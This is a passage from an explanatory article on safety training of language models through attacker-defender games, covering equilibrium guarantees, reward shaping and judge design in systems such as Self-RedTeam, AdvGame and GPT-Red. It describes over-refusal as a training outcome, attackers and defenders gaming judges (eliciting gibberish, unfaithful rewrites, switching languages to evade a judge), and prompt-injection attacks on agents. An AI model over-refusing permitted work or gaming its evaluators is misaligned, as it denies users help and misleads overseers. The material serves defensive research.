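The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt $y^0$. Against an attacker that always sent $y^0$, the defender would score −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well as that attacker, or it would switch, so the defender's equilibrium score is also −1. But a defender that refuses everything scores at least 0 against any attacker. The defender would gain by switching to that policy, so the original attacker and defender were not in equilibrium.

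The argument requires refusals to score at least zero on every prompt. Liu and colleagues consider this realistic because most reward models rate both harm and helpfulness, and a refusal is safe but unhelpful. The attacker must also be able to send any prompt. If the training attacker writes only short English messages, the theorem doesn't cover long ones or other languages. "Safe" here means that the judge gave the answer a score of at least zero. If the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a good one, the equilibrium defender may well give that answer. Liu and colleagues also point out that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach one.

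### A defender that randomises

The proof treats the defender's reply to a prompt as a single fixed answer. Language models usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next. Write $\bar r(y)$ for the defender's average score on prompt $y$, and $V$ for its average score over the attacker's prompts. The same reasoning then gives

$$\bar r(y) \;\ge\; V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \;\ge\; V(\pi_A^*, \text{always refuse}) \;\ge\; 0$$

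The defender's average score on $y$ can't be below its equilibrium score, or the attacker would always send $y$. The equilibrium score can't be below what refusing everything would earn, or the defender would refuse everything. These bounds apply only to the average, so individual responses to $y$ can still score lower.

Suppose there are two possible prompts. One is plainly harmful, and the best the defender can do is refuse it and score 0. The other has a good answer that scores +1 and an unsafe answer that scores −1. The attacker always sends the harmful prompt, and the defender always refuses it. On the other prompt, the defender would give the good answer 60% of the time and the unsafe one 40% of the time, for an average score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The attacker won't switch to that prompt, because the defender's score would rise from 0 to 0.2. The defender never receives that prompt, so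 its unsafe answers don't lower its score. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would answer the second prompt unsafely 40% of the time.

If the equilibrium score is 0 and the best safe answer to a prompt scores $g$, the defender can answer that prompt unsafely at most $g/(1+g)$ of the time. That is half the time if $g = 1$ and never if $g = 0$, as on prompts where refusing is the best option. The gap therefore affects only prompts on which a good answer earns credit.

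The room that a guaranteed average leaves for unsafe answers also shrinks as the equilibrium score rises. In training, Liu and colleagues reward the defender both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. In an idealised version of their game, where every prompt has a reply that earns the full reward, the equilibrium score is the maximum, so the guarantee rules out even a single unsafe answer.

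### A theorem that covers every answer

Wen and colleagues close the gap with the subgame perfect equilibrium from the previous section, in which the defender responds optimally to every prompt and not only to those it receives. They assume that for every prompt there is a fallback answer, such as a refusal, with a defender's reward $r_D$ of at least 0. At any subgame perfect equilibrium, then,

$$r_D(y_A, y_D) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } y_A \text{ and every } y_D \text{ with } \pi_D^*(y_D \mid y_A) > 0$$

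The proof considers one prompt at a time. An optimal defender gives only answers that earn the highest reward possible on that prompt, since any other answer would lower its average. The fallback earns at least 0, so the highest reward is at least 0, and so is the reward of every answer the defender might give. The 60/40 defender is not optimal because it could do better on the second prompt by always giving the good answer.

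Wen and colleagues describe their guarantee as stronger than that of Liu and colleagues. Its conclusion is stronger, but it also rests on a stronger assumption. Subgame perfection already requires the defender to give the best available answer to every prompt, and if a safe answer with a reward of 0 or more is always available, the best answer can't be unsafe. Liu and colleagues assume only that the defender responds well to the prompts it receives. Their guarantee extends to other prompts because the attacker would switch to any prompt where the defender's average reward was lower.

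The difference is in the equilibrium. Wen and colleagues also present it as one between simultaneous and sequential play, which is misleading because the defender in Self-RedTeam reads the prompt before it answers too.

Neither condition is easy to reach by training. Wen and colleagues consider an exact subgame perfect equilibrium intractable for large language models, so they approximate one by training the attacker and defender in turn. In each turn the defender trains only on prompts that the current attacker generates, so it isn't trained to give the best answer to other prompts. A designer can look for violations of the weaker guarantee by training a fresh attacker to find prompts with an average below 0. But an attacker rewarded for the defender's average score isn't trained to find a prompt that averages 0.2 and draws an unsafe answer 40% of the time.

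### When the attacker has other aims

In a general-sum game, a Nash equilibrium doesn't guarantee even the defender's average score against other users. Suppose the attacker earns 1 whenever it obtains someone's personal data and nothing otherwise. The defender refuses all requests for personal data but always complies with requests for malicious code, for which it scores −1. The attacker gains nothing from malicious code, so it doesn't ask for any, and the defender never loses a point. Neither side can gain by changing its policy, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would give malicious code to anyone who asked for it.

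The proof for Self-RedTeam fails when the attacker has its own objective, because the proof assumes that the attacker will switch to $y^0$. A zero-sum attacker would switch because it gains whatever the defender loses, but an attacker with its own objective switches only if the unsafe answer increases its own reward.

The theorem of Wen and colleagues still holds here because its proof doesn't use the attacker's reward. A designer who gives the attacker its own objective can therefore aim for subgame perfection, but will have to supply prompts that this attacker wouldn't send. These could come from a fixed set of requests or from a second attacker with a zero-sum score. Liu and colleagues already take half of the defender's training prompts from a dataset, without having the attacker rewrite them.

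### Refusing everything

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the game behind the Self-RedTeam theorem has some equilibria where the defender is safe but useless and others where it is safe and as helpful as possible. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious prompts on which no answer scores above 0. Then a defender that refuses everything is playing a best response, and so is an oracle that refuses malicious prompts and gives the most helpful safe answer to all others. Both score 0 against this attacker, so the game gives the designer no reason to prefer the oracle.

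Subgame perfection does favour the oracle when helpful answers earn credit, because refusing a prompt with a +1 answer is not optimal. If the judge scores only safety, subgame perfection doesn't rule out refusing everything either. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show this in *Reflections and Fragments* for mosaic attacks, conversations in which each exchange looks harmless but the whole adds up to harm. In their game, the defender scores −1 if a malicious conversation ends in harm and 0 otherwise, and the attacker scores the opposite. They assume that a conversation in which the defender refuses every message never counts as harmful. Refusing everything therefore scores 0 against every attacker, which is the highest possible score, so it is optimal and forms a Nash equilibrium with any attacker policy.

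Self-RedTeam's training avoids this trap with its harmless seeds. The mosaic paper proposes a different remedy, which keeps safety and helpfulness apart:

$$\max_{\pi_D \in \mathcal{D}_0} \; \min_{\omega \in \Omega_{\text{ben}}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[B(\tau, \omega)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the set of defenders that never fail against any attacker, $\omega$ is one of the harmless purposes $\Omega_{\text{ben}}$ that a user might have, and $B(\tau, \omega)$ measures from 0 to 1 how helpful the conversation $\tau$ was for that purpose. The designer considers only defenders in $\mathcal{D}_0$ and picks the one that is most helpful to its worst-served honest user. Refusing everything is still allowed, but its helpfulness is 0, so any safe defender that gives every honest user some help beats it. The formulation also rules out the 60/40 defender's trade, in which credit for good answers offsets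 unsafe ones.

According to La Malfa and colleagues, solving the mosaic problem requires the defender to remember enough of the conversation to know whether answering the current message could complete something harmful. A fixed number of recent messages is not enough in general, since the message that matters may have come earlier. They call this memory a watchman, a summary that the system updates after every message. If the watchman perfectly separates moments when answering is safe from those when it is risky, the best defender refuses at the risky moments and gives its most helpful answer at the others.

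This result depends on several further assumptions. The most important is that any risky moment in an honest conversation could also occur in a malicious one, where answering would certainly cause harm. The defender can't tell the two conversations apart, so a defender that never fails has to refuse in both.

If an imperfect monitor misses a risky moment with probability at most $\delta$, the chance of failure over $N$ turns is at most $N\delta$. A 1% miss rate could allow failure in up to 10% of ten-turn conversations. The 1% has to hold even at the worst moment, because an attacker can steer towards whatever the monitor misses. The paper constructs a monitor that has an arbitrarily small error rate on a fixed distribution of conversations but fails every time against an attacker that targets its errors.

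The experiments in the mosaic paper train on a judge's verdicts instead of solving the constrained problem. The trained defenders became safer partly by refusing more. On WildJailbreak, a public set of adversarial requests, training cut a Qwen model's attack success rate from 15.4% to 7.3%, but raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 1.4% to 6.7%. For a Gemma model, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, and the refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 0.1% to 10.6%.

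### Which added rewards keep the game zero-sum in effect

Designers rarely train on the contest score alone. They add reward shaping terms, such as a reward for correct format, and usually a penalty for drifting from a reference model, often the model as it was before training. The two rewards then no longer sum to zero, but the game may still be strategically zero-sum.

Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number never changes its best responses, and neither does adding an amount that depends only on what its opponent does. If the saboteur in the guard game received an extra 2 whenever the defender guarded B, it would strike exactly as before, because it can't control where the guard stands. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) proves that, among changes that alter each player's payoff in each outcome separately,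 only combinations of these two preserve best responses in every game. Other changes may be harmless in a particular game, but the designer has to check them.

A game is strategically zero-sum if such changes can turn it into a zero-sum game. According to *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019), Moulin and Vial defined and characterised this class in 1978. *Two Algorithms for Computing Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2019) uses a matrix condition that, for payoff tables, amounts to finding a number $\gamma > 0$ with

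$$u_A(d, a) + \gamma\, u_D(d, a) = f(d) + g(a)$$

for every defender move $d$ and attacker move $a$. In other words, after rescaling, whatever the two payoffs fail to cancel must split into a part that depends only on the defender's move and a part that depends only on the attacker's.

The thief from the guard game passes the test with $\gamma = 0.8$. The sum is 0 when the defender guards the target that the thief strikes, 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 when the defender guards A and the thief strikes B, and 1 − 3.2 = −2.2 when the defender guards B and the thief strikes A. Setting $f$ to −2.2 for guarding B, $g$ to 2.2 for striking B, and both to 0 otherwise gives the correct sum in all four cases.

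A bonus that depends only on a player's own move also passes. The designer could subtract the same amount from the other side's reward without affecting that side's choices, and the game would be zero-sum again. But the bonus can change the incentives of the player receiving it, and so move the equilibrium. Suppose the saboteur loses 1 point for each strike on A, whether or not it succeeds. The defender's equilibrium policy then guards A 60% of the time instead of 80%. An attacker that ignores this penalty and always strikes A inflicts an average loss of 1.6, twice the original 0.8. The game is still strategically zero-sum, but the guarantee now covers the defender's loss minus the attacker's penalty.

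In a game of prompts and answers, the attacker moves first, so the average of any scoring term on its prompts depends only on its own policy. The defender responds to those prompts, so the average of any scoring term on its answers depends on both policies.

| Added term | Leaves best responses unchanged in every game? | Keeps the game strategically zero-sum? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying one side's reward by a positive number | Yes | Yes |
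| A term that depends only on the opponent's move | Yes | Yes |
| Attacker's format bonus | No | Yes |
| Attacker's validity bonus, for keeping the seed's intent | No | Yes |
| Attacker's drift penalty | No | Yes |
| Defender's format bonus | No | Not in general |
| Defender's drift penalty | No | Not in general |

The format bonuses barely weaken the safety guarantee. An attacker can send any text in the correct format, so it can earn the bonus with any prompt. A defender that refuses in the correct format earns the full bonus and a game score of at least 0, so its best answer must also have a game score of at least 0. Wen and colleagues give only the attacker a format bonus because enforcing the format on the defender reduced its general ability.

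Self-RedTeam's validity bonus rewards the attacker if the judge classifies the rewritten prompt the same way as the seed, as harmful or harmless. The seeds include both classes, so the attacker can send any prompt and receive the full bonus when the seed is of the same class. The attacker can therefore still punish an unsafe answer to any prompt, as the proof requires.

The drift penalty is harder to assess. For the defender it is

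$$-\beta \; \mathbb{E}_{y_A \sim \pi_A}\Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_D(\cdot \mid y_A) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_A)\big) \Big]$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The average runs over the attacker's prompts, so the term depends on both policies. The attacker doesn't receive what the defender pays. A designer could restore the zero sum by paying it to the attacker, but that would reward prompts for pulling the defender away from its old behaviour, whether or not the new answers are unsafe.

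How much this matters depends on $\beta$. For a given prompt, the best policy under the penalty makes each answer's probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_D \mid y_A)\, e^{r/\beta}$. Liu and colleagues use $\beta = 0.01$, so if refusing scores 0 and an unsafe answer scores −1, the odds of refusing rise by a factor of $e^{100}$ relative to the reference model. The penalty then has almost no effect on the optimal policy unless the reference model almost never refuses. With $\beta = 1$, the factor would be only 2.7, and a defender whose reference model answered unsafely 90% of the time would still do so about 77% of the time.

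The attacker's drift penalty can keep weaknesses from showing up in training. Suppose the defender fails on one 50-token prompt, whose tokens each have a one-in-ten chance under the reference model, and scores 0 on all others. At $\beta = 0.01$, the best attacker policy sends this prompt about three times in ten million, too rarely for it to turn up in training. In an exact equilibrium, even this small probability would be enough to make the defender answer the prompt well. A weakness that many prompts share is easier to find, since their probabilities add up.

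In conversations with several turns, designers often want to reward progress before the outcome is known, but these rewards can change the equilibria. La Malfa and colleagues show in the mosaic paper that the equilibria stay the same if each per-turn reward equals the change in some progress score whose starting and final values are fixed, because the rewards then add up to the same total whatever happens. In their example of a reward that does change the equilibria, every outcome scores 0, so answering and refusing are equally good for the defender. Adding one point for answering makes always answering the defender's only optimal policy.

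The paper's training rewards don't meet the condition, because the final progress score varies with the conversation. To measure how far these rewards are from zero-sum, the paper writes the attacker's reward as $U + C$ and the defender's as $-U + C$, where $C$ is the part both sides gain or lose together. In malicious conversations, $C$ is 0 for a successful attack, 0.10 for partial success, −0.15 when the defender refuses and −0.50 when the attacker never posed a real threat. At an equilibrium of the actual rewards, neither side could gain more than the spread of $C$ by deviating in the zero-sum game. The paper puts the spread at 0.50, but its own figures give 0.60. This bound is loose, because the zero-sum part contains a progress term that ranges over 1.5 points.

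### Treating the extra rewards as constraints

Liu and colleagues justify their extra rewards differently. In an appendix, they keep the game score unchanged and treat the format and validity terms as limits on the policies each side may use. Valid policies follow the format. A valid attacker can also still produce harmless prompts, and a valid defender doesn't refuse harmless requests. Within these limits the game is zero-sum, and they state that their theorem applies without modification.

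The proof needs a repair because the constraints exclude the defender it uses, which refuses everything. They also exclude its attacker, which always sends the same prompt, whenever that prompt is harmful. The argument works again with a defender that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones safely, and an attacker that sends its one prompt only for seeds of the same kind, harmful or harmless. The constrained theorem therefore needs a defender that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, while the original needed only one that could refuse.

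In training, finite bonuses and penalties stand in for the limits. Liu and colleagues argue that the resulting game approaches the constrained game as these bonuses and penalties grow. As evidence that theirs are large enough, they cite safety gains on their benchmarks and the defender's win rate on harmlessness, which settles near 100%. The win rate comes from play against the training attacker, so it is weak evidence about prompts that this attacker doesn't send. The appendix doesn't discuss the drift penalty.

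### When training uses a stand-in for the real score

Sometimes the designer can't train on the real score. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) studies supervised image classification rather than reinforcement learning. An attacker makes small changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it, and the real score is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Gradient methods need a score that changes smoothly, so designers usually substitute the cross-entropy loss, which the defender minimises and the attacker maximises.

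The stand-in is an upper bound on the error, so the defender can limit the error by lowering the bound. Raising the bound doesn't guarantee the attacker a higher error.

Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can produce one of two images. For the first, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the others 0.10 each. The predicted label is still correct, and the cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.11 \approx 2.21$. For the second, the correct class gets 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. The predicted label is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only $-\ln 0.49 \approx 0.71$. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first image, which the classifier still labels correctly. A defender that trains on such images learns from failed attacks, so the zero-sum guarantee for the real score no longer applies.

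Robey and colleagues give each side its own objective. The attacker maximises the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong class beats the correct one. This margin is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong, so an attacker that reaches the maximum finds a successful attack whenever one exists. The defender still minimises the cross-entropy, now on the images this attacker produces. The training objectives are general-sum, but the underlying contest over errors is still zero-sum because the attacker, unlike the thief, has no goal beyond causing errors.

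On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the new attack matched AutoAttack, a leading but much more complicated method. Defenders trained with it were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training. They also avoided robust overfitting, in which a classifier becomes less robust on new images as training continues.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a smooth score, so the designer of a language-model game can reward the attacker directly when the judge rules an answer unsafe. The problem can return when the designer adds graded rewards to speed up learning. In the mosaic experiments, the attacker also earns points for partial progress towards harm, even in conversations that never become harmful. Robey and colleagues' reasoning implies that the attacker's training score should be high only when the defender has actually failed, and that the defender's should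 be low whenever it has.

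## Scoring attackers and defenders that are language models

In the guard game, the rules determine who wins each round. When the attacker and defender are language models, the rewards depend instead on a judge model's verdicts, and training tends to exploit any gap between those verdicts and what the designer intended. The choice between zero-sum and general-sum scoring affects which of these gaps can increase the attacker's reward.

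### From verdicts to an outcome score

Self-RedTeam's judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Liu and colleagues build the rewards from four terms, each a fixed amount that a player gains or loses.

| Term | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Gains if the reply is harmless, loses if it is harmful | The opposite |
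| Refusal | Gains for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, loses for the reverse | The opposite |
| Format | Gains if its output separates private reasoning from the public message, loses otherwise | The same rule, applied to its own output |
| Faithfulness to the seed | None | Gains if the rewritten request is of the same kind as the seed, harmful or harmless, loses otherwise |

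The harm and refusal terms make up the zero-sum contest, and the other two are reward shaping. If the harm and refusal amounts are both 1, the contest has these payoffs:

| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
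| Harmless | Harmful | 0 | 0 |

A safe reply to a harmful request earns the defender nothing unless it is a refusal. Many developers would prefer a reply that leaves out the dangerous part and offers related safe information to a flat refusal, but this scoring trains the defender to refuse. The last row shows why the harm amount should be larger than the refusal amount. Otherwise, some unsafe replies would not score below zero, which the safety theorem from the previous section requires.

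MAGIC uses the same two contest terms, with a judge that can also label a reply "controversial". Wen and colleagues count controversial replies as harmful. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's score plus a format term of its own:

$$R_D = R_{\text{harm}} + R_{\text{ref}}, \qquad R_A = -R_D + R_{\text{fmt}}$$

As the previous section explained, such a term leaves the game strategically zero-sum.

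Other designers grade the harm instead of asking for a yes or no. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, call their system Safety Self-Play, or SSP. Its judge rates each reply from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for a reply that fully serves the harmful purpose. A rating of $S$ gives

$$r_{\text{att}} = \frac{S-1}{4}, \qquad r_{\text{def}} = \frac{5-S}{4}$$

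A rating of 2, for example, gives the attacker 0.25 and the defender 0.75. The two rewards always add up to 1, so subtracting 0.5 from each would make them zero-sum without changing either side's best responses.

Wang and colleagues argue that complementary scores stabilise training because the two sides' scores cannot both rise at once. If the scores were unrelated, an attacker rewarded mainly for well-formed requests could send weak attacks forever to a defender rewarded for safe replies, and both would score well. In SSP, the attacker scores higher only if the defender's replies get worse.

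SSP also multiplies the attacker's reward by a weight $\lambda$. A single network plays both roles, so the weight determines how strongly training pulls that network towards attacking. If the two players were separate, the weight wouldn't change their best responses.

### Why a negated score can reward gibberish

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against giving the attacker the negative of the defender's score. They want the defender to answer harmless requests helpfully and to deflect harmful ones by replying with safe, related information. A defender that produces gibberish does neither, so it fails. Under zero-sum scoring the attacker then succeeds, which they think makes its task too easy.

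Suppose the attacker has two ways to handle a harmful request. One makes the defender produce gibberish 60% of the time. The other gets real compliance 10% of the time. If the defender scores 1 for a good deflection and −1 for anything else, the negated score gives the attacker on average

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-1) = 0.2 \quad \text{for gibberish}, \qquad 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.8 \quad \text{for compliance}$$

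The attacker therefore learns to make the defender produce gibberish. The defender then trains mostly on prompts that confuse it and gets little practice at refusing harmful requests.

In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues' system, the attacker has a different objective. It scores when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a harmless one. An attacker that scores 1 for compliance and 0 for any other reply averages 0.1 from the second approach and 0 from gibberish. The attacker therefore has a reason to make the defender mistake harmful requests for harmless ones and vice versa.

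This makes the game general-sum, but only because the defender can produce gibberish. If the defender gets 1 for deflecting a harmful request and the attacker gets 1 for getting compliance, their rewards add up to 1 when the defender deflects or complies, and to 0 when it produces gibberish. Both can get 0 but they can't both get 1, so the swap also avoids the problem that worried Wang and colleagues.

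Complementary scores don't always reward an attacker for eliciting gibberish. SSP rewards its defender for avoiding harm, regardless of the reply's quality. A gibberish reply serves no harmful purpose, so a judge that follows SSP's scale should rate it near 1, which gives the attacker almost no reward. Eliciting gibberish is rewarded when the defender's score depends on more than harmlessness and the attacker receives the negative of the whole score.

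Self-RedTeam and MAGIC both have a refusal term that creates this problem on harmful seeds. If the judge classifies gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, both sides score 0 in the payoff table above. When the gibberish approach fails and the defender refuses, the attacker scores −2, so the approach averages −0.8. The approach that gets compliance 10% of the time averages −1.6, so the attacker does better by causing gibberish. With the harm term alone, the gibberish approach would average −1 and the other approach −0.8.

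The objection applies more to training than to the equilibrium. At equilibrium in the negated game, a defender that can always deflect well would produce no gibberish. Before then, as the defender learned to avoid gibberish, the attacker would switch to the other approach once gibberish worked less than 10% of the time. Paulus and colleagues argue that in practice training on the negated score won't get close to the equilibrium. Their experiments vary the judge, the attacker and the training algorithm, but none changes only the attacker's reward, so the evidence for changing that reward is indirect. One drawback of the swap is that AdvGame's attacker no longer looks for prompts that make the defender produce gibberish, although the defender still loses when it does.

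### Harmless requests and ordinary work

Including harmless requests prevents the defender from getting a perfect score by refusing everything. With the payoffs above and half the requests harmless, a defender that refuses everything scores 1 on average, while one that refuses only the harmful requests scores 2.

SSP has no check against refusing everything. Wang and colleagues train on 5,000 harmful goals and no harmless ones, and a refusal always gets the best rating, so refusing everything is an optimal defender policy in their game. Any tendency to answer harmless requests has to come from the model's earlier training.

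In Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame, the attacker rewrites harmless seed requests to look suspicious, so the defender has to judge what a request asks for and can't rely on its wording. This works only if the attacker is good at rewriting. Paulus and colleagues trained a Llama defender whose compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking requests fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. They attribute the drop to the attacker, which was too weak to write the more difficult requests of this kind. They note that adding varied harmless requests written in the style of attacks is a known remedy, but they left it out to isolate the contest between the two models.

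*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler system, AdvGRPO, whose attacker handles only harmful goals. A judge scores from 0 to 1 how far the defender's reply achieves the goal, and the defender receives 1 minus that score. Harmless requests go straight to the defender, which receives a separate score for helpfulness. The attacker receives no reward for provoking a refusal, which makes it more realistic than Self-RedTeam's. But the defender doesn't practise on harmless requests that an attacker has made to look dangerous.

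When the defender is an AI agent that reads email, searches the web or edits files, its ordinary tasks can take the place of harmless requests. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider plants in material an agent will read. The developers take an existing task, such as coding or research, and let the attacker alter part of what the agent reads while doing it. The defender earns reward for ignoring the planted instructions and finishing the original task, and the attacker earns reward for reaching a set goal, such as getting the agent to leak data.

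Wallace and colleagues describe these rewards as typically asymmetric. If the defender abandons its work at the first suspicious email, the attack fails but the task remains undone, so both sides lose, as can also happen in AdvGame. If the designer scored task completion separately from resistance, an agent that finished its report but leaked a file would earn credit for the report while the attacker earned credit for the leak. Rewarding the defender only when it both completes the task and resists the attack prevents both sides from earning credit in the same episode.

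OpenAI scores other tasks symmetrically. In some, a user tries to make the defender break a developer's rule, such as keeping a PIN secret. A program can check whether the defender broke the rule, and often gives the two sides opposite rewards. In tasks about harmful requests, a rubric measures how close the defender's reply comes to a maximally harmful answer. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving safe help. The scoring is therefore closest to zero-sum when the defender only has to follow a rule, and further from it when the defender also has other work to do.

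### Attackers that win by invalid play

An attacker can also score without making the defender fail in any way the designer cares about, for example by changing the question. If the attacker is given a harmless seed and is supposed to provoke a refusal, it could instead turn the seed into a harmful request and try to get a harmful answer. Self-RedTeam's faithfulness term discourages this by deducting points when the kind of request changes, but the attacker can still gain more points than it loses.

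Suppose all the amounts are 1, a faithful rewrite provokes a refusal 10% of the time, and an unfaithful one gets a harmful answer 60% of the time. The faithful attacker earns −1.8 from the contest and 1 for faithfulness, a total of −0.8. The unfaithful attacker earns 0.4 from the contest and loses 1, a total of −0.6, which is 0.2 higher. If the defender also learns, it will start to refuse the harmful requests and this advantage disappears. The advantage may explain why the share of faithful rewrites fell to about 60% when Liu and colleagues trained the attacker alone against a fixed defender.

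MAGIC's reward has no faithfulness term, and its refusal term depends on whether the seed was harmful, whereas Self-RedTeam's depends on whether the rewritten request is. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless request, the defender should answer it, but the formula penalises it for not refusing. With both amounts at 1, each side then gets a contest score of 0, which is better for the attacker than the −2 it gets when its rewrite stays harmful and is refused. The defender would earn 2 by refusing the harmless request, so such exchanges teach it to over-refuse. The contest score does nothing to prevent this, but Wen and colleagues first train the attacker on example rewrites and use a drift penalty to keep it near that starting point, which may limit the problem.

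A validity gate removes the incentive to produce invalid attacks by giving them no credit. In AdvGame, a separate judge decides whether each rewritten request keeps the seed's intent. An unfaithful request never wins a comparison against a faithful one, however the defender responds, and the defender doesn't train on it. In GPT-Red, the attacker may alter only material that a real outsider could reach, such as a single search result or an unprivileged file. Programs and language models check each attack against these limits, and an invalid attack receives a reward of 0.

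A reward of 0 for invalid play deters cheating only if a failed honest attack earns at least 0. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, an attacker that succeeds 10% of the time averages −0.8, so it would learn to cheat if invalid play scored 0. The reward for invalid play has to be no higher than the reward for the worst valid outcome. AdvGame applies the strictest version of this rule by treating an unfaithful request as having a reward of minus infinity.

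Bullwinkel and colleagues found that both players need gates, which are rules that give certain outputs a score of 0. In long exchanges, their attacker often started answering the harmful goal itself instead of asking the defender. Headings, code blocks and numbered lists are signs of this, so any attack containing them gets 0 for prompt quality. The defender gets 0 if the goal was in English and more than 30% of the letters in its reply come from a non-Latin alphabet, because it could otherwise evade the judge by switching languages.

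OpenAI adds two filters to its tasks about harmful requests. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change, because the reply would give the user nothing new. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

A judge can also credit a win by mistake. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia against guardrails, which are filters on a chatbot's inputs and outputs. When the researchers checked early results by hand, they found that the rewards could overstate the number of real breaches. Some attacks lacked the content they were supposed to get past the filter, so the filter had missed nothing. In other cases the judge credited a breach of the targeted policy when the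 reply had broken a different policy or none. Attacks without the required content now earn no reward, and the judge has to tie each breach to the policy under test. An empty reply or an unreadable verdict counts as a failed attack, and training ignores it. Only the attacker learned in this project. When both sides learn and the defender's score is the negative of the attacker's, a false win also punishes the defender for a reply that was fine.

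### Scores or comparisons

A scalar judge gives each reply a number, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two replies. Paulus and colleagues chose pairwise judging because, according to earlier research they cite, language models are better at comparing texts than at scoring them consistently.

In AdvGame, the attacker writes two requests for each seed, and the defender writes two replies to each faithful request. For each request, the judge picks the reply that better deflects if the seed is harmful, or better complies if it is harmless. The judge then compares the two requests by applying the opposite criterion to their winning replies. The attacker therefore trains against the defender's better replies, which Paulus and colleagues found produced a slightly better final defender. Training makes the winning texts more likely relative to the losing ones and penalizes drift from the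 starting model.

The comparisons still imply a reward $R$ if the probability that reply $y$ beats reply $y'$ follows the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(y) - R(y'))}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Because only differences matter, adding the same number to the rewards of all replies to a request changes nothing. The useful test is therefore whether the attacker's preferences are the exact reverse of the defender's, since it makes no sense to ask whether the two sides' rewards add up to zero in each outcome. In AdvGame the preferences are not exact reverses, because the defender prefers a deflection to gibberish but the attacker has no reason to prefer gibberish to a deflection.

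As a test, Paulus and colleagues had the judge score each text separately and then compared the scores. Attack success rates rose from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak. The defender also did worse on a test of open-ended chat. Yet training rewards were higher with separate scores, which suggests that the models were exploiting the judge's mistakes. A smaller judge also produced higher training rewards than a larger one, and Paulus and colleagues suspect the same cause.

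The advantage of pairwise judging may depend on the training algorithm. GRPO scores several attempts at the same prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. When Paulus and colleagues used it, pairwise judging again improved safety but made the defender noticeably less useful, so they reported the scalar version. They also found GRPO training unstable.

Bullwinkel and colleagues got stable training from GRPO with scalar scores. Their judge rates each reply on several criteria and multiplies the ratings, which makes it hard to earn a high score by doing well on only one. For example, a detailed reply on the wrong subject might get 0.9 for detail and 0.1 for relevance. Its product is 0.09, while its average is 0.5. Training remained stable in all four versions of the method they compared, with three runs of each. They also trained the attacker in advance and updated the two models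 in turn, so the scoring rubric may not be the only reason for the stability. Still, the result shows that scalar judging can work in attacker-defender training. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better reward models might solve part of the problem.

Another difficulty arises when a player has several scalar scores. Suppose the attacker's success scores range from 0 to 1 across a group of attempts, while its prompt-quality scores range only from 0.8 to 0.9. If the designer adds them, prompt quality hardly affects which attempts beat the average. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore rescale each score within the group, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, before combining them. Without this step, the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 30.4% rather than 21.8%, but the results varied so much between runs that the size of the benefit from rescaling is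 uncertain.

Self-RedTeam's judge is a classifier trained to give yes-or-no labels, so it doesn't have to grade or compare responses. Liu and colleagues trained one defender with their usual judge, WildGuard, and another with a newer judge, Qwen3Guard. The defender trained with Qwen3Guard did better on 8 of 11 safety measures, even though the evaluation relied partly on WildGuard. That would be surprising if the method's safety gains came from exploiting WildGuard's mistakes.

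### The systems side by side

| System | Literally zero-sum? | What the defender earns reward for | What the attacker earns reward for | Failure the design targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Contest score yes, total reward no | Harmless replies, correct refusals and answers, correct format | The negative of the contest score, plus format and faithfulness to the seed | Refusing everything; rewrites that change the seed's intent |
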